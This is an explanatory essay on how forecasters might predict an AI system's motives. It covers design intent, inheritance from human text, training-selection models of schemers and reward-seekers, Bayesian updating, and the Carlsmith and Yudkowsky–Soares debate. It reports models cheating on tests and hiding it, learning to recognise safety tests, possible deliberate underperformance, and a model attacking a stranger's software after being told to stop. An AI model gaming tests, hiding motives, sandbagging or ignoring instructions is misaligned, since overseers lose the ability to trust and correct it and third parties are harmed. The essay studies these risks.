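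Preferences may have more influence on what a model recommends and whether it helps than on how well it performs a task. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed effects or none on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. Preferences may affect persistence and quality differently, since a model can write every page equally well but stop sooner.

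People's behaviour also often differs from what they say they value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the correlation between the values models reported on a questionnaire and those they chose in the dilemmas was only 0.32, but it was not much higher for the human volunteers, at 0.41. So a weak link between reported values and choices doesn't by itself show that a model has no values.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated what models cared about in two ways, from simple one-off choices and from their moves in strategic games with a partner. The models gave more weight to the partner's winnings and to the environment in the one-off choices than in the games. The difference was especially large for the environment, which every model seemed to value highly only in the one-off choices. Predictions based on those choices would therefore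 have overestimated how considerate the models were in the games.

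## Ways to predict an AI's goals

Bostrom thought people could predict an AI's goals even if intelligence places few limits on them, because people usually know more about a machine than how intelligent it is. His 2012 paper describes three ways to predict the motives of a superintelligent agent. Forecasters can ask what its designers want, which human mind served as its template, and what almost any agent in its position would have reason to do. Two more methods have become important for language models. Forecasters can work out which motives the training would reward, and they can test the finished system.

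### Designers, templates and instrumental reasons

To predict an AI's goals from its design, a forecaster has to know who will build it, what goal they want it to have, and whether they are skilled enough to give it that goal. If they are, the AI will pursue the goal, and a more intelligent AI will pursue it more resourcefully. This method can work before the AI exists. For example, a forecaster could predict the goal of an AI from a company that made only clip-makers or only staple-makers by knowing the company's name.

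It is fairly easy to find out what today's AI developers intend, but less certain that they can achieve it. Anthropic presumably didn't want Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to cheat at programming. But as Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, it sometimes wrote programs that just returned the answers the tests expected. One user reported that the model apologised when he pointed this out, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. A forecast based on Anthropic's intentions would have been right about most of the model's work but would have missed the cheating.

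Bostrom's second method is inheritance. His example in 2012 was whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a person's brain into software. To predict the copy's goals, a forecaster would need to know the person and how accurate the copy was. A copy of a woman devoted to her children would probably start out devoted to them, and might remain so after engineers made it far more intelligent. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt its motives.

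Language models learn from the writing of millions of people, including stories about fictional characters, so a forecaster can't predict a model's goals by looking up one person's motives. The forecaster needs to know which characters the model has learned to play, which of them post-training favours, and how consistently the model stays in that character. The evidence on personas suggests that predicting from the favoured character works fairly well for a chat assistant's manner and many of its preferences, but less well once something pushes the model out of character.

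An AI trained on human text may also not inherit human motives. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, learning to predict an angry person doesn't make an AI angry.

Carlsmith sees more promise in the human text that language models are trained on. Evolution couldn't have made early humans want to spread their genes, because nobody had the concept of a gene. But a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before post-training begins, so post-training can give it motives based on those concepts.

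Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *If AIs are trained on human data …*, another of their supplements. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare. The monkeys are far more likely to succeed, but the task is still hopeless. The comparison holds only if an AI's motives have to match ours about as exactly as the monkeys' typing has to match *Hamlet*. Much of their disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether the match has to be that exact.

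Bostrom's third method, prediction from instrumental reasons, requires a forecaster to know only that the agent's goal lies some way in the future and that the agent has ways to pursue it. The forecaster can then predict some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources, but not what the resources are for. The method fails if the agent cares only about the next few minutes, or if the drawbacks of gaining power would outweigh the benefits for the agent.

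### Motives that training would reward

Developers shape a language model's motivations indirectly, by rewarding behaviour, which gives more influence to whatever inside the network produced it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) base a prediction method on this in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They define a motivation as anything in the network that promotes actions predicted to lead to a certain result. The forecaster lists the motivations a model might have, works out how a model with each one would behave in training, and estimates how much that behaviour would strengthen the motivation.

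Their main example is an AI that writes computer code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a second AI. Suppose that a task has ten tests, two of which contain mistakes and demand a wrong answer, and that the second AI gives up to five points, partly for comments that sound impressive. The rewards might look like this:

| What the model aims for | Tests passed | Rating | Reward |
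|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers want | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The highest possible reward | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Power after its release | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Passing every test and impressing the rater | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The model that does what its developers want gets the lowest reward, because it won't write wrong code to satisfy a faulty test. The other three behave the same way in training, although they want different things. The power-seeker, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a schemer, seeks reward only because a model that scores badly may never be released, or further training may remove its motive. They call the model in the last row a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motives that together happen to earn a high reward.

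These models could behave very differently after release. The schemer would look for ways to gain power, whatever its long-term goal was. The kludge's behavior would depend on its particular mixture of motives, and it might go on writing code much as it did in training. Developers may be able to tell some of them apart before release by credibly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows its developers will then try to train the tendency away. A competent schemer should refuse, because accepting would endanger its release.

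The intended motive earns less reward in this example, but it may still survive, because training can only reward what a model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris say that many current models probably finish training without trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded. They compare their method to Bayes' rule. Success in training is like evidence for a motive, and the forecaster has to combine that evidence with how likely the motive was to begin with.

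Those starting probabilities are hard to set:

- Pretraining on human text favours human-like motives, though less so as developers add more training by reward.
- A very large number of different long-term goals would turn a model into a schemer, which makes schemers more likely.
- A model that wants reward for its own sake can skip the reasoning about how reward serves some distant goal. This saves time, so training may favour it over a schemer.
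- Narrow habits are faster still, but they are little help with unfamiliar tasks, so varied training should favour more general motives.

Nobody knows how much weight to give each of these considerations, so the method is better at showing that motives other than the intended one are plausible than at identifying the right one. Developers can also use it to find ways to make the intended motive more likely. In the example, correcting the two faulty tests would remove part of the advantage of the other three models.

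To use the method on a real system, a forecaster has to know what the developers reward, how they decide which models to release, and how well the model understands its own situation. Even then, the order of events in training may matter. For example, a model that loses points for cheating early on may never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. Developers also test their models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. This should remove many models with bad motives, but it may spare those that hide their motives well.

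The largest gap may be what happens after training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up from May 2026, says the original account left out how an AI's own reflection affects its motives, though reflection might turn out to be their main cause. It also predicts that motives will change as AIs gain better memories and pass information to each other. Many human motives come from culture, and a forecaster who knew only what helped our ancestors reproduce would have missed them.

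### Testing the finished system

A forecaster can also study what a system does, regardless of how it came to have its motives. This requires access to the system and situations in which different motives would lead to different behavior. The results predict what the system will do in similar situations, though the preferences measured so far have predicted poorly how much effort models put in.

In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith pointed out that developers can train a system, put it in an unfamiliar situation and see what it does, which evolution never did. Offering our distant ancestors reliable contraception, for example, would soon have shown that they didn't want children above all else. With enough such experiments, researchers might learn to predict how a given change in training affects a system's behaviour in other situations.

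A system that deliberately hid its motives would ruin these experiments, because it would behave as the researchers hoped until it had a real opportunity to act on them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns that even without deception, training might improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying motives. Mallen and Shlegeris say this could happen if developers who keep finding bad behaviour train the model on situations very like their tests, and the model learns to behave well in tests or to recognise them. They think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

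Asking the model what it wants is a weak test too. Developers train assistants to say they are friendly and eager to help, so an assistant would say this whatever drove its behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares note that ChatGPT would explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, yet it encouraged such delusions in long conversations. They allow that the cause may have been ChatGPT losing track of what it knew after several hours, rather than a different goal.

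### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a single observation should change a forecast. Suppose a new model might have one of three motives: a human-like wish to help, a desire for some proxy that training rewarded (such as high test scores), or a desire for something else. The *AI Goals Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of near-future AI development, would count power and knowledge among the proxies if the model came to want them because they had been useful in training.

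All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| | Wish to help | Proxy | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that such a model solves a hard maths problem | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability after it solves the problem | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Chance that such a model exploits a loophole in a test | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability after it exploits the loophole | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

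Solving the maths problem doesn't change the forecaster's probabilities, because a model with any of the three motives would be equally likely to solve it. Exploiting the loophole does change them, because its likelihood depends on the motive. To find the new probabilities, the forecaster multiplies each motive's starting probability by the chance that a model with that motive would exploit the loophole, which gives 0.04, 0.24 and 0.06. Dividing each of these by their sum, 0.34, gives the last row.

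An AI's ordinary good behaviour is often no better a guide to its goals than the maths. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that an AI that does what really helps people and one that does what gets people to say it helped can fit the same training data equally well.

The conclusion about the loophole depends on the assumption that a helpful model would exploit it only 10 per cent of the time. Mallen and Shlegeris mention that a model rewarded for matching faulty tests might come to believe its developers wanted this. If that belief led a helpful model to exploit the loophole 40 per cent of the time, the final probabilities would be 0.35, 0.52 and 0.13. The proxy would still be the most likely motive, but only modestly more likely than at the start. Researchers could learn more by telling the model plainly that they don't want it to use the loophole and running the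 task again.

Capability would be evidence about goals if models with some motives were more likely to be capable than models with other motives. Suppose models solve very hard maths problems mainly after heavy training by reward, and this training also tends to make them want proxies. The chance of success might be 0.8 for a model that wants a proxy and 0.5 for a model with any other motive. If a model succeeded, the probability that it wants a proxy would rise from 0.40 to 0.52, and the probability that it wants to help would fall to 0.32. The maths result would be a clue to how the developers trained the model, just as planning skill was a clue to which company had built a machine.

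A low score could also be evidence about a model's motives, if the model could easily have done better. A schemer might do badly on purpose if it expected developers to restrict a model that looked too capable. To recognize this, researchers would need another way to find out what the model could do.

### How much human-likeness matters for safety

If we can't be sure that an AI's motives are human-like, it matters whether strange motives are dangerous. Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are built out of concepts that people would recognise, whether or not people have those motives. A machine that wanted paperclips, and meant by "paperclip" what we do, would have human-like motives. So an AI with human-like motives would be easier to understand, but not necessarily kind.

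Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have strange motives because many different motives can produce the behaviour that developers reward. Their example in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than …* is an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, all of which lead it to paint the barn, and it would most likely have a mixture of such preferences. If the AI became much more intelligent, it might find better ways to get bright colours or approving looks, and might stop painting the barn.

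Yudkowsky and Soares make their best point about capability in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* Current AIs only occasionally meet situations very unlike their training, but a superintelligent AI would meet them constantly because it would keep finding and inventing new options. Similarly, most of the food in a modern supermarket would have been extraordinary to our ancestors, and we eat it every day. If a strange motive affects an AI's behavior only in unusual situations, the AI could behave well for years and then, once it became superintelligent, behave badly nearly all the time without any change in what it wanted.

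Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals with enormous power. If those goals were even slightly wrong, the world that suited it best might contain almost nothing that people value. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, which mostly means rejecting certain actions, such as lying to its developers or resisting shutdown. He also thinks that motives for rejecting actions can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster.

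Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people also disagree about a few odd cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them can't be trusted. Carlsmith expects small errors to matter much less when an AI only has to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable than when it searches for whatever best fits its concept. Sorting photographs into cats and other things is a task of the first kind, and producing the most catlike picture possible is a task of the second.

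How well this works depends on what else the AI is trying to do. Suppose it is choosing among 1,000 plans for making money, and ten of them are dishonest but still "schmonest". If it picks a plan at random, the chance of a dishonest one is 1 per cent. But suppose those ten are also the most profitable, and the AI takes the most profitable schmonest plan it can find. If it considers 20 plans at random, it has about an 18 per cent chance of finding one of the ten. If it considers 500, it is almost certain to find one. Its motives are the same in both cases, but it is much more likely to choose a dishonest plan when it can search through more plans.

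Carlsmith considers this problem, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor", one of the two main difficulties for his approach. The other is giving the AI's scruples the right weight. If they are too weak, the AI will override them when enough is at stake, and if they are too strong, it will be too cautious to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they call it a "fragile and delicate endeavor" to make an AI suspend its usual problem-solving whenever its programmers want to correct it. They add that researchers have struggled to define the right behaviour even in very simple models.

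Carlsmith replies that nobody has shown that a small error in these scruples would usually lead to catastrophe. It might only make the AI behave oddly or be less useful. An AI that wanted some power would also have to think that trying to seize it was worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that a superintelligence could take over with almost no difficulty or risk, so even a slight desire for power would be enough to make it try. Carlsmith thinks that less powerful systems would face real obstacles and risk of failure, so their scruples might outweigh that desire.

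He also thinks that developers can avoid some of the sudden changes that worry Yudkowsky and Soares. They could make an AI more capable while it had no opportunity to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at its new level, and only then give it more freedom. The AI would still meet new situations, but its mind would already have been tested. This seems much safer than letting a system become more intelligent and more powerful at the same time, but it depends on developers being patient and on the AI not deceiving them in the tests.

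Strange motives may also be easy to satisfy. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares them to hunger, which rarely makes people dangerous when food is cheap. If a model wanted high scores, developers could give it high scores so that it had less to gain by getting around their controls. This wouldn't work for a motive that could never be fully satisfied, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many motives to have at least one like that.

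In late 2025, Carlsmith observed that AIs had not yet been caught reasoning that they were alien to humanity and should therefore take over. When they misbehaved, they usually did so for reasons people could understand, such as finishing a task. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project in July 2026 fits that description, though its understandable aim did not protect the stranger. In a few of the later simulations, the model continued even after researchers had told it not to attack, which counts against Carlsmith's hope that AIs will follow instructions reliably enough to be safe.
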